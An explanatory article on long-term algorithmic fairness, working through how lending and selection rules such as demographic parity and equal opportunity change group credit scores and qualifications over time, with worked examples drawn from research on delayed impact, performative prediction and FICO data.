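# Long-term fairness: how algorithmic decisions change the groups they will judge later

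## What does it mean for a decision to be fair to a later population?

Long-term fairness is the study of how differences between social groups change as an institution keeps making decisions about their members. It grew out of algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that deals with discrimination by predictive models. Banks, employers and universities use such models to choose among applicants, and most attempts to make the choice fair compare the groups in one dataset at one time. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this static fairness. Its weakness is that it assumes the population stays the same. A loan, a job or a university place changes the person who gets it, and a refusal can change a person too, so an institution's decisions today partly shape the applicants it will face in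 five years.

### One lender and two groups

Suppose a bank's customers fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in some characteristic such as race or sex, and members of A have lower credit scores on average. This set-up follows *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), but the numbers here are only illustrative. The bank lends to anyone who scores 620 or more, so a woman in group A with a score of 640 gets a loan. If she repays it, her score rises by 40 points to 680, and the bank approves her next application. If she defaults, her score falls by 80 points to 560, and the bank rejects her next application. In this model a refusal doesn't change her score, so she can't borrow from this bank again as long as the rule stands.

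The bank cares about her qualification, meaning her ability to repay, but it cannot see that directly and uses the score as a stand-in. It follows a threshold policy, which approves everyone at or above a cut-off score. The cut-off may differ by group, though that can create legal problems. The selection rate is the share of a group that the bank approves. If π(x) is the fraction of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the probability that the bank approves a person with that score, then the selection rate is the sum of π(x) × τ(x) over all scores.

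### Two criteria, worked by hand

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. With D = 1 for an approval and G for the group:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different test, equal opportunity, which looks only at people who would in fact repay (Y = 1):

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

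Each side of that equation is a true positive rate, the share of qualified people the bank approves. Here are ten applicants, with information that no real bank has in advance.

| Group A score | Would repay? | Group B score | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | yes | 740 | yes |
| 640 | yes | 700 | yes |
| 600 | no | 660 | yes |
| 560 | no | 620 | yes |
| 520 | no | 560 | no |

The average score is 604 in group A and 656 in group B, a gap of 52 points. Suppose the bank tries three rules, and that scores then change as before, rising 40 points for a repaid loan, falling 80 for a default, and staying the same after a refusal.

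| Cut-offs (A / B) | Selection rates (A / B) | True positive rates (A / B) | Score gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 / 650 | 1/5, 3/5 | 1/2, 3/4 | 68 |
| 600 / 650 | 3/5, 3/5 | 2/2, 3/4 | 76 |
| 620 / 620 | 2/5, 4/5 | 2/2, 4/4 | 68 |

The first rule fails both tests, the second satisfies demographic parity, and the third satisfies equal opportunity. The third rule makes no mistakes, since everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does, but it violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues raise this as an objection to demographic parity. They also object that a bank can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each.

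With cut-offs of 600 and 650, the bank approved an applicant in group A who then defaulted and fell to 520. If the same ten people apply again in a second round and the bank keeps its cut-offs, it approves two of five in group A and three of five in group B, so demographic parity no longer holds. The bank could restore it by lowering A's cut-off to 560, which means lending to another person who will default, or by raising B's to 720, which means refusing someone who would repay. Under the 620 rule, equal opportunity still holds in the second round, but the gap between the groups has grown from 52 points to 68.

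If the applicant with 600 points had repaid, both groups would have gained equally under the second rule and the gap would have stayed at 52. The criterion does not determine what happens to the gap, because checking it requires only the joint statistics of decision, group and true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. The statistics describe one set of people at one time. They do not include how far a default sets someone back or whether a refused applicant ever returns.

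*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that parity, once reached, will last. In its simplest model, chance alone temporarily drives two equally placed groups apart, and a very small advantage for one group, working through network effects, is enough to make the separation persist.

### Four ways a decision reaches the next population

In a feedback loop, decisions change people or data, and those changes shape later decisions. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops by which part of the decision process each one affects. Their scheme is more detailed than most purposes require, and four channels of feedback are enough for following a population over time.

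A decision can change a person's qualifications, meaning what they are able to do. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better salary, or it can become a debt the borrower struggles to repay. Being hired gives a person experience. Pagan and colleagues distinguish this kind of change from a change in the person's recorded features. A repaid loan raises a credit score whether or not the borrower has become any better at repaying, so two groups' scores could converge without their real circumstances becoming more alike.

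People also change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. A strategic agent is a person who changes their features when they expect the benefit to outweigh the money and effort required. Some of these changes are investment, such as taking a course that raises a loan applicant's income and therefore their ability to repay. Others are gaming, such as moving debts between accounts before applying, which raises the applicant's score without improving their ability to repay. The two can look identical to the bank.

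Decisions can change who applies later. When a university admits few people from one group, members of that group may stop applying, and in the extreme case none of them apply. Pagan and colleagues give a second example, from speech recognition. Products that work badly for non-native speakers lose those users, so the developer then gets training data almost entirely from native speakers, and the product gets even worse for non-native speakers. The company may have trouble noticing the problem because the users who would complain have left.

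An institution's decisions affect what data it records. An employer learns how good its hires are but not how good the people it turned away would have been, and a bank sees repayment only from people it lends to. Researchers call such records selective labels. In policing, the effect can reinforce itself. Gohar and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ensign and colleagues in which sending more officers to an area produces more recorded incidents there, which are then used to justify sending more officers. Selective records create a feedback loop only if the institution retrains its model on data that its own decisions have filtered.

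In practice the channels overlap. A group that stops applying also stops generating data, so a bank that underestimates how likely its members are to repay has no way to find out. But Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as preserve or strengthen it, and some proposals for ending group inequality depend on loops that reduce bias.

### Predictions that change what they predict

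Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the distribution they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this effect a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank judges an applicant risky and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the reaction to a prediction can also make it false.

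Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed distribution of people. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives back the same θ. This is a kind of equilibrium in which decisions and population reproduce each other, but another model may have a smaller error on the distribution that results from deploying it.

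A toy case from the same paper shows the difference. Suppose there are two types of people, and the chance of a good outcome is ½ + μ + εθ for one type and ½ − μ − εθ for the other. The model predicts ½ + θ and ½ − θ. Here μ sets the difference that exists anyway, and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Set both to 0.2. A model fitted as if predictions had no effect has θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The error is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33. This last model exaggerates the difference, since the actual chances are only about 0.27 from ½, but it has the lowest error because moving the chances towards 0 and 1 makes outcomes easier to predict. If the two types are two social groups, the most accurate of these models also produces the largest gap between them.

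Performative prediction does not specify why a population changes. It assumes only that people's data shifts smoothly as the model changes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts this with models of strategic agents, which start from what each person stands to gain.

### What would count as fair, later on?

Gohar and colleagues sort the existing definitions of long-term fairness into families. The most direct approach adds up a static fairness criterion over many rounds and compares the groups' totals, but this can mislead. Suppose a bank approves every qualified applicant in January and refuses every one in February. Group A has 10 qualified applicants in January and 90 in February, while group B has 90 in January and 10 in February. Each group's monthly approval rate averages 50%, but the bank has approved 10 of A's 100 qualified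 applicants and 90 of B's. To avoid this problem, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2023 to sum each group's approvals and qualified applicants separately over all rounds, then divide the first total by the second.

Under another family of definitions, a rule is unfair if refused people in one group would have to change more than those in another to get a different answer. A third family considers only the final state. Under a 2023 definition by Tang and colleagues, a sequence of decisions succeeds if, after a set number of rounds, people's underlying qualification is statistically independent of their group.

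These ideas can conflict. A bank that wants groups to be equally qualified ten years from now may have to treat today's applicants in a way that fails a fairness test applied now. Gohar and colleagues list the tension between fairness at each step and fairness over the whole period among the field's open problems.

### Where the questions came from

Economists studied this question first. Gary Becker's 1957 theory traced discrimination to employers' distaste for certain groups. In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow showed that it could arise without any such distaste, when employers cannot observe a worker's skill and use group membership as a clue. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, stress that Phelps began with an existing difference between the groups, while Arrow's model can produce one between groups that started out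 identical, because employers' low expectations discourage workers from acquiring skills and so prove correct. In the 1990s economists turned to remedies. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether the gains from affirmative action would outlast the policy. A temporary quota can work if it moves both groups to the same equilibrium, but Fang and Moro report that the models typically leave unequal outcomes possible even when employers comply.

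Machine learning researchers took up the question about twenty-five years later. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, built directly on the economics. In their model, firms must hire equal proportions of each group into entry-level jobs but may hire as they like afterwards. Workers' good records raise their group's reputation, which lowers the cost of training for those who come next, until the constraint is no longer needed. Work on credit scores and predictive policing followed in 2018. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, asked how people change their own qualifications in response to a model, and by 2020 the field had simulation studies and the theory of performative prediction. But Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, observe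 that researchers still commonly weigh accuracy against fairness on a static historical dataset. They prove that this can overstate the sacrifice that fairness requires, since under certain conditions a fairer policy is better for one side, and no worse for the other, when each policy is applied to the population it has produced. They also find that a lender whose losses depend on accuracy can gain because its applicants have become less qualified.

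### The question of accountability

A rule can pass every fairness check on the day an institution deploys it and still widen a gap between groups years later. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a lending simulator where the lender's decisions change both people's wealth and their willingness to apply. A lender trained for equal opportunity met that criterion early. After that, the constraint no longer affected its decisions, and it behaved like a lender trained only to maximize profit. Between 15 and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying.

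This simulation shows only that such an outcome is possible, but the outcome would make responsibility hard to assign. An auditor who checked for equal opportunity soon after the lender met the criterion would have found nothing wrong. A later audit comparing approval rates among qualified applicants would miss the women who had given up applying. The lender could truthfully say that it had kept to the standard it was given. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity determines whether the lender still owes something to the people its rule discouraged, or who should have noticed that they were discouraged.

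## Can a fairness rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

It can, at least in a model of lending. In the example with ten applicants, the bank equalised its selection rates by lending to a member of group A who then defaulted and lost 80 points. Liu and colleagues worked out when such losses outweigh the gains across a whole group. This depends on how much a default hurts the borrower compared with the bank, and on the size of the group.

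### One round of lending

The earlier example gave each applicant a known outcome. The full model uses probabilities. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. The bank earns u₊ on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, on a default, so its expected profit on a loan is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

The borrower's score changes by c₊ after repayment and by c₋, also negative, after a default. The expected change is

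Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

With π(x) for the share of a group at each score and τ(x) for the approval rate there, as before, the change in the average score of group j is a sum over all scores:

Δμⱼ = Σ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

A refused applicant adds nothing to this sum, because her score stays the same. If the sum is negative, Liu and colleagues say the policy causes active harm to the group.

In the credit-score experiment, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. If ρ is the probability of repayment, a loan raises the expected score only when 75ρ is greater than 150(1 − ρ), which means ρ must be above 2/3. If the bank gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults, it needs a higher probability, above 0.8, to expect a profit.

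| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 | 67.5 − 15 = +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 | 52.5 − 45 = +7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 | 37.5 − 75 = −37.5 |

A fairness rule can do some good in the middle row. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying gains from a loan on average, but a bank that only wants profit won't make it. In the bottom row, the loan is bad for both the borrower and the bank.

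### The outcome curve

Now suppose that 20% of the people in group A would repay with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.5. The bank approves people from the highest score down, and its selection rate determines how far down it goes.

| Selection rate in group A | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 56% | +10.5 |
| 84% | 0 |
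| 100% | −6 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these numbers the outcome curve. It rises, flattens and then falls, because each additional applicant is less likely to repay than the last.

A profit-maximizing bank lends to 20% of the group, which is the benchmark for every other policy. At rates between 20% and 56%, the group does better than it would under that bank. This is relative improvement, and the best rate for the group is 50%. Between 56% and 84%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would under the profit-maximizing bank. This is relative harm, as is any rate below 20%. Above 84%, the average score falls, which is active harm.

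### Why the profit-maximizing bank does no active harm

This bank lends only to people on whom it expects a profit. Liu and colleagues assume that every loan with a positive expected profit is also expected to raise the borrower's score. This holds in the example because a default costs the bank four times what it gains from a repayment, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice what a repayment adds. The bank therefore lends only to people whose probability of repaying is above 0.8, while a loan is expected to raise the score of anyone above 2/3. Every loan the bank makes is thus expected to raise the group's average score.

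The assumption is reasonable for ordinary loans, since a bank can lose the whole amount it lent and can gain only the interest, but it does not hold for every lender. If fees are so high that a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5. It would then lend to people with a 60% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 15 points on average, and nothing in the model prevents this.

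The result also concerns averages. Among borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying, one in ten still defaults and loses 150 points. A bank that approves only a fifth of group A does the group no active harm but leaves out most of the possible borrowers. In this model, refusals do damage by widening the gap between the groups, because the other group gains 75 points more often.

### When a fairness criterion leads to too many loans

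Suppose each member of group B repays with probability 0.9 for 90% of the group and 0.5 for the remaining 10%. Without constraints, the bank approves 90% of B and 20% of A. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate, and the bank picks the most profitable one.

To find that rate, suppose the bank starts with a common rate of 50% and raises it. Each extra loan in B earns 0.5 and each extra loan in A loses 1.5. If A is less than a quarter of the population, the gains in B outweigh the losses in A, and the bank raises the rate to 90%. If A is larger, the bank stops at a lower rate. The same reasoning works for equal opportunity, except that the bank must match true positive rates. The table gives A's selection rate and the change in its average score.

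| A's share of the population | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20%, +10.5 | 20%, +10.5 |
| 40% | 50%, +12.75 | 50%, +12.75 |
| 22% | 90%, −2.25 | 50%, +12.75 |
| 18% | 90%, −2.25 | 93%, −3.2 |

The people in group A have the same characteristics in each of these rows. Demographic parity gives A the best result the model allows when A is 40% of the population, but it lowers A's average score when A is 22%, because over-lending to a small minority costs the bank little. When A is the majority, it gains nothing from either criterion, because the bank complies by cutting its lending to B from 90% to 20% under demographic parity and to 27% under equal opportunity.

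At 18%, equal opportunity harms A slightly more than demographic parity does. The bank approves 94% of the people in B who would repay, so it must approve the same share of repayers in A. To do that, it has to lend to many applicants in A who are as likely to default as to repay, because many of A's repayers are among them. Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule can determine which criterion is better for the disadvantaged group.

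A narrower claim can be proved. Suppose the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but group A's is lower, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. Suppose also that lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would raise its mean score. Then equal opportunity improves A's scores wherever demographic parity does, and for some population shares it improves them while demographic parity causes active harm.

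### When equal opportunity leads to too few

If a profit-maximizing bank would approve a smaller share of A than of B, demographic parity never makes it lend less to A. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to A below the profit-maximizing level, which Liu and colleagues call surprising.

A fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect, here called A, when the chance of repayment varies widely within that group. Suppose 40% of A would repay with probability 0.95 and the other 60% with probability 0.1, while half of B would repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. The profit-maximizing bank approves only the likelier repayers in each group, which is 40% of A and 50% of B. It therefore already approves 86% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 56% in B, even though A's lower approval rate makes it look like the group that needs help.

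Equal opportunity requires the two figures to match. To comply, the bank can either lend at a loss to B's weaker half or turn away good applicants from A. Turning applicants away is cheaper unless A is well over half the population. When the bank does this, A's selection rate drops from 40% to 26%, and its average score rises by 16.6 points instead of 25.5. About a third of A's best applicants lose their loans because of a rule meant to protect them. Liu and colleagues show that this can happen even when group A is behind group B at every score level.

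### If the scores are wrong

So far the bank has known everyone's true chance of repaying. Suppose instead that it wrongly gives half of A's best applicants only a 70% chance. A profit-maximizing bank now lends to only 10% of the group, and the average score rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. More policies exceed this lower benchmark, so the range of lending rates that produce relative improvement widens from 20–56% to 10–70%.

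Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group when it maximizes profit or follows demographic parity, and under one further condition when it follows equal opportunity. A fairness rule that raises the group's selection rate is then less likely to raise it too far. A regulator who believes that scores understate a group's ability to repay therefore has a better case for either fairness criterion.

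The evidence on whether real credit scores underestimate repayment differs by group. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted. Black borrowers, on average, did worse than other borrowers with similar scores, which suggests that scores overestimated their repayment and makes over-lending more likely.

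I would not read the second finding as being only about the borrowers, and neither did the report's staff, who lacked data on wealth and employment history.

The same report found that Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers, after allowing for their scores. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, so lenders' pricing may explain part of the difference in repayment.

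### What happened with real credit scores

The Federal Reserve report also supplied the data that Liu and colleagues used to test their model. Congress had asked whether credit scoring disadvantaged minorities, but nobody could tell because credit records don't include race. Federal Reserve staff combined the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, from June 2003 and December 2004, with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. On a scale where 50 is the median, the average score was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people. More than half of the Black people in the sample had scores in the bottom fifth.

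Researchers call this the FICO data, although the scores are TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion. Hardt and colleagues prepared the dataset for their work on equal opportunity, and it has been a standard test case since. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses it to study applicants who game their scores, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses it to study a different fairness criterion.

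Liu and colleagues set the Black and white shares of the population at 18% and 82%, and kept the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. They let the chance of repayment at a given score differ by race, as it does in the data. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximization did. When the bank lost ten times as much, neither criterion caused active harm. That bank needs a repayment probability of about 0.91 to break even, so it lends cautiously to everyone, and matching the two groups' selection rates no longer leads it to lend to applicants with such low scores.

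In earlier work on the same data, Hardt and colleagues found that a lender keeps 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. So demographic parity, the criterion that hurt Black borrowers here, also cost the lender more in that earlier work.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the phrase "real credit scores" suggests. The public files contain only group-level figures: each group's size, its score distribution, and the percentage of people at each score who had a bad outcome. Nobody can follow a person from a loan to a later score. The 75, the 150, the 4 and the 10 are all assumptions. A "default" in the data means falling at least 90 days behind on any account, which is not the same as failing to repay a particular new loan. The experiment therefore starts with a realistic population, but everything that happens to it afterward comes from the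 model. Liu published the code in *delayedimpact*, so anyone can rerun the experiment with other numbers.

### Aiming at the outcome directly

Liu and colleagues propose that a bank directly maximize the increase in group A's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. The solution is again a threshold policy. The bank lowers A's cut-off until it reaches the top of the outcome curve or the profit limit.

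In the first version of group A, the curve peaks at a selection rate of 50%. To raise the rate from 20% to 50%, the bank lends to the people with a 70% chance of repaying and loses an average of 0.5 per loan, or 0.15 per member of the group. If it budgeted for a third of that loss, it could raise the rate to 30%. However small group A was, the bank would never lend to the people with a 50% chance of repaying, because its policy for A no longer depends on B.

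This approach doesn't guarantee that the gap between the groups will shrink, since B's scores may be rising faster. It also relies on the bank knowing how a loan affects a borrower's score. Suppose the bank believes that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points, but the true figure is 300. When it raises A's selection rate to 50% as planned, the group's average score falls by 3.75 points. The profit-maximizing bank would have raised the average by 7.5 points without knowing how defaults affect scores. Liu and colleagues leave errors in the outcome model to future work.

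### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

A bank can give a fairness criterion some weight without meeting it exactly. Valdrighi and colleagues ask how much weight is sensible once the bank's policy has changed the population.

They give fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the lender chooses the policy that minimizes

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

Each weight produces a policy that is Pareto-optimal on today's population, meaning that no other policy improves one of the two quantities without worsening the other. On that population, then, a fairer policy always leaves the lender worse off. After the lender applies a policy, people's scores change, and the lender applies the same policy again. One weight dominates another if its policy does at least as well on both quantities in this second round and strictly better on one.

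By the main theorem, if certain conditions hold, there is a positive weight below which every policy is dominated by a fairer one. The key condition is that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state refusal would leave them in. For a lender that loses money only on loans it makes, this means that repaying a loan makes people more likely to repay the next one.

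The argument has three steps, illustrated here with the bank that gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. First, giving fairness a little weight lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, so the bank accepts applicants whose probability of repayment is just below 0.8, its break-even point. It expects to lose almost nothing on these loans.

Second, these people are worth more to the bank later if it accepts them now. Suppose that repaying a loan raises an applicant's chance of repaying the next one from 80% to 90%. If the bank refuses her now, it will earn nothing from her next time. If it accepts her, there is an 80% chance that she repays and is then worth 0.5 to the bank, and a 20% chance that she defaults and the bank turns her away next time, earning nothing. Her expected value in the second round is therefore 0.4.

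Third, the applicants do not end up with more refusals. Those the bank refused the first time are refused again, since a refusal never raises a score in this model, and those who borrowed and repaid are accepted again. Only some of those who defaulted drop below the cut-off, and the stricter policy would have refused them both times. The fairer policy therefore remains fairer while the lender's position improves.

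The second step requires that repaying a loan makes people more likely to repay the next one. In this model, a person who gains 75 points becomes as likely to repay as everyone else with the new score. If a repaid loan raised her score but left her chance of repaying at 0.8, the bank would expect no profit from lending to her in the second round, and the argument would fail.

The comparison also leaves out the lender's losses in the first round, which are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point but matter for those further below it. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, and repaying would raise that to 85% for the next loan. The bank can expect to lose 0.5 on the first loan and earn about 0.18 in the second round. Accepting her therefore loses money overall, even though it looks like a good decision when only the second round is counted.

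### Two ideas of fairness, and the numbers

The theorem depends on the definition of unfairness. Valdrighi and colleagues consider two definitions. The Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, measures only how the worst-off group fares, and the egalitarian one measures the gap between the groups. If every refusal counts equally, closing that gap amounts to demographic parity.

Under the Rawlsian version, a higher weight never reduces any group's acceptance rate, because making the better-off group worse off doesn't improve fairness by that measure. Under the egalitarian version it does, because it narrows the gap between the groups, so the lender may raise the advantaged group's cut-off and lose good customers from that group. The theorem still holds if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group doesn't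 overtake the advantaged one.

The two versions give very different results on the FICO data. The lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. The cut-off for white applicants stays near 600 at every fairness weight under the Rawlsian version, but rises to 700 at a weight of about 0.4 under the egalitarian version. White applicants are 88% of this population, so the losses on them outweigh the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender does best in the second round by giving fairness no weight.

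Valdrighi and colleagues tried three settings, which differed in how many points a borrower gains by repaying. A default always lowered the score by 150 points and a refusal by 50. Small weights on Rawlsian fairness were dominated in all three settings. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight that is not dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
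|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 0.27 | about 550 |

The more a repaid loan helps the borrower, the more weight fairness should get. The weights have no meaning outside this experiment because they apply to quantities the researchers rescaled, so a weight of 0.19 does not mean giving up 19% of profit. The cut-offs are easier to interpret, and a drop from 655 to 580 substantially changes who gets a loan.

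### Gaining from worse borrowers

These results apply to a lender that loses money only on bad loans. Many machine learning systems are instead designed to maximize accuracy, which also counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this small difference can reward a lender for harming its applicants.

In a simple example, repaying a loan leaves a person's score unchanged and defaulting lowers it. An applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses her, she comes back unchanged, and the lender again has a 50% chance of being wrong about her. If the lender accepts her and she defaults, her chance of repaying falls to 10%, so the lender can refuse her next time with only a 10% chance of error. Averaged over repayment and default, accepting her lowers the lender's chance of error in the second round from 50% to 30%, but only because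 a default makes her less likely to repay another loan.

The same thing happened on the FICO data when scores could only fall. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants became less qualified, while measured fairness and the lender's accuracy both improved. The fairer policies were better for both sides by the definition of dominance. A lender that counted only the profits and losses on its loans saw no such improvement.

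A fairness measure can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, as equal opportunity does, and suppose refusals damage people's finances more than defaults do. The refused applicants become less able to repay, so refusing them again no longer counts, and the group appears to be doing better. Anyone who uses these methods should therefore check how people's qualifications have changed, as well as the two quantities in the formula.

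### Where the two papers agree

The two papers mostly agree about who should get a loan, although one warns that fairness criteria can backfire and the other says that too little fairness can be wasteful. In both, the case for extra lending concerns people who are slightly too risky for a profit-maximizing lender but likely enough to repay that a loan helps them. If repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, these people have a repayment probability between 2/3 and the lender's break-even point. Below 2/3, loans lower scores on average. A small weight on fairness leads a lender to approve people above that threshold, while strict demographic parity can force it to approve people far below it.

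Liu and colleagues judge a policy by its effect on a group's average score, while Valdrighi and colleagues judge it by refusals and the lender's loss. A policy could reduce both refusals and the lender's loss but still cause active harm by lowering the group's average score.

The two experiments also treat refusals differently. In the 2018 experiment, a refusal leaves the score unchanged, while in the 2026 one it lowers the score by 50 points. For someone with an even chance of repaying, a loan lowers the expected score by 37.5 points, so it is worse than a refusal in the first experiment and better in the second. This change alone lowers the repayment probability above which a loan is better than a refusal from 2/3 to 4/9. Liu and colleagues note that a real refusal may lower a credit score slightly, but much less than a default does. Fifty points is a third of the penalty for a default,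 which seems high for the score itself, though being refused may hurt people in ways that a credit score does not record.

Neither model accounts for people who stop applying, as women did in the Eutopia simulator, or who change their behaviour to suit the rule. More importantly, both cover only one step. Liu and colleagues stop once the scores have changed, and Valdrighi and colleagues stop after applying the same policy once more. Liu and colleagues defended this choice in 2018 by arguing that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than any lending rule. But a bank that reviews its system will set new cut-offs for a population that the old ones produced, and the new cut-offs will change that population again. D'Amour and colleagues simulated such repeated rounds in 2020.

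## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds?

The long-run outcome depends mostly on how people's qualifications change after a decision, which is the part of the models with the least data behind it. To follow a group over many rounds, it helps to track the share of its members who are qualified instead of their individual scores. Each person in these models has some chance of being qualified in the next round, and nobody plans ahead or games the rule.

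### A group as a single number

Let q(t) be the qualified share of a group in round t. An unqualified person becomes qualified with probability g₀, and a qualified person stays qualified with probability g₁. Then

q(t+1) = g₀(1 − q(t)) + g₁q(t)

At an equilibrium the share reproduces itself. Setting q(t+1) and q(t) to the same value q gives q(1 − g₁ + g₀) = g₀, so

q = g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀)

Suppose 80% of qualified people in both groups stay qualified each round (g₁ = 0.8), but the share of unqualified people who become qualified (g₀) is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, perhaps because B has better schools. The qualified share of group A settles at 0.1/0.3, or one third, and that of group B at 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If half of each group is qualified at the start, A's share falls to 45%, 41.5% and 39% over three rounds, while B's rises to 55%, 57.5% and about 59%.

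Where a group starts does not affect where it ends up. Its distance from equilibrium is multiplied each round by g₁ − g₀, which is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. If a one-off training scheme lifts A to 60%, A therefore falls to 38% after five rounds and 34% after ten. Closing the gap permanently requires changing g₀ or g₁.

### How one rule can have two outcomes

Decisions can change those probabilities. Suppose now that the two groups respond identically. In each, g₁ is 0.8, and g₀ is 0.3 if the decision-maker selects at least half of the group and 0.1 if it selects fewer. This difference may arise because selected people pass on what they learn. Suppose also that the decision-maker recognises qualified people perfectly and selects all of them and no one else.

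Both one third and 60% are now equilibria of the same system. If A starts at 45% and B at 55%, A falls to one third and B rises to 60%, although they differ only in where they started. A temporary push that lifts A just past 50% is enough here, because the higher g₀ then raises it to 60%.

### An accurate classifier that ends up selecting nobody from one group

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, built a harsher version of this trap. They track each group's average score, and an institution with a fixed number of places takes the people with the highest scores. By assumption these are exactly the people who will succeed, so the classifier makes no mistakes and satisfies equal opportunity. Each round, a group loses a fraction of its average score and gains an amount proportional to its selection rate:

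new average = (1 − α) × old average + β × selection rate

In one example, the protected group has 100 members, the other group has 200, and there are 50 places, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. The protected group's average starts at 1.6 and the other group's at 1.7. In the first round, the institution selects 15.5% of the protected group and 17.3% of the other group, and the averages move to 1.57 and 1.71. The gap grows by about 40% a round at first. Eventually the protected group's average falls to zero and none of its members gets a place, while the other group's average settles at 2.5.

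Under demographic parity, each group has a selection rate of one sixth regardless of its scores, so the gap between the groups' average scores halves every round and both averages settle at 5/3. By then, the top scorers in each group are also the top scorers overall, so the classifier is perfectly accurate again.

That is a strong case for demographic parity, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In this model, being selected always helps a group and never harms the person selected, so demographic parity cannot select too many people. In lending it can, because a borrower who defaults is worse off for having received the loan. Demographic parity also redistributes scores without raising their total. With 50 places, everyone's scores sum to 500 in both final states, and the larger group ends up at 5/3 instead of 2.5.

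Whether a small gap grows also depends on how scarce places are. Near equality, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − α + α ln(m/n), where m is the population and n the number of places, so the gap grows only when there are places for fewer than about 37% of people. With 150 places instead of 50, a small gap would shrink by about 15% a round even without a fairness rule, though a group that started far enough behind would still fall to zero. Paaßen and colleagues say the model is not necessarily realistic and offer it as proof that such contexts can exist.

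### Two ways to comply with demographic parity

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, assume much less about how a group responds to decisions. They use the update equation above and let g₀ and g₁ be almost any smooth functions of how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selects from the group. The functions are the same for both groups.

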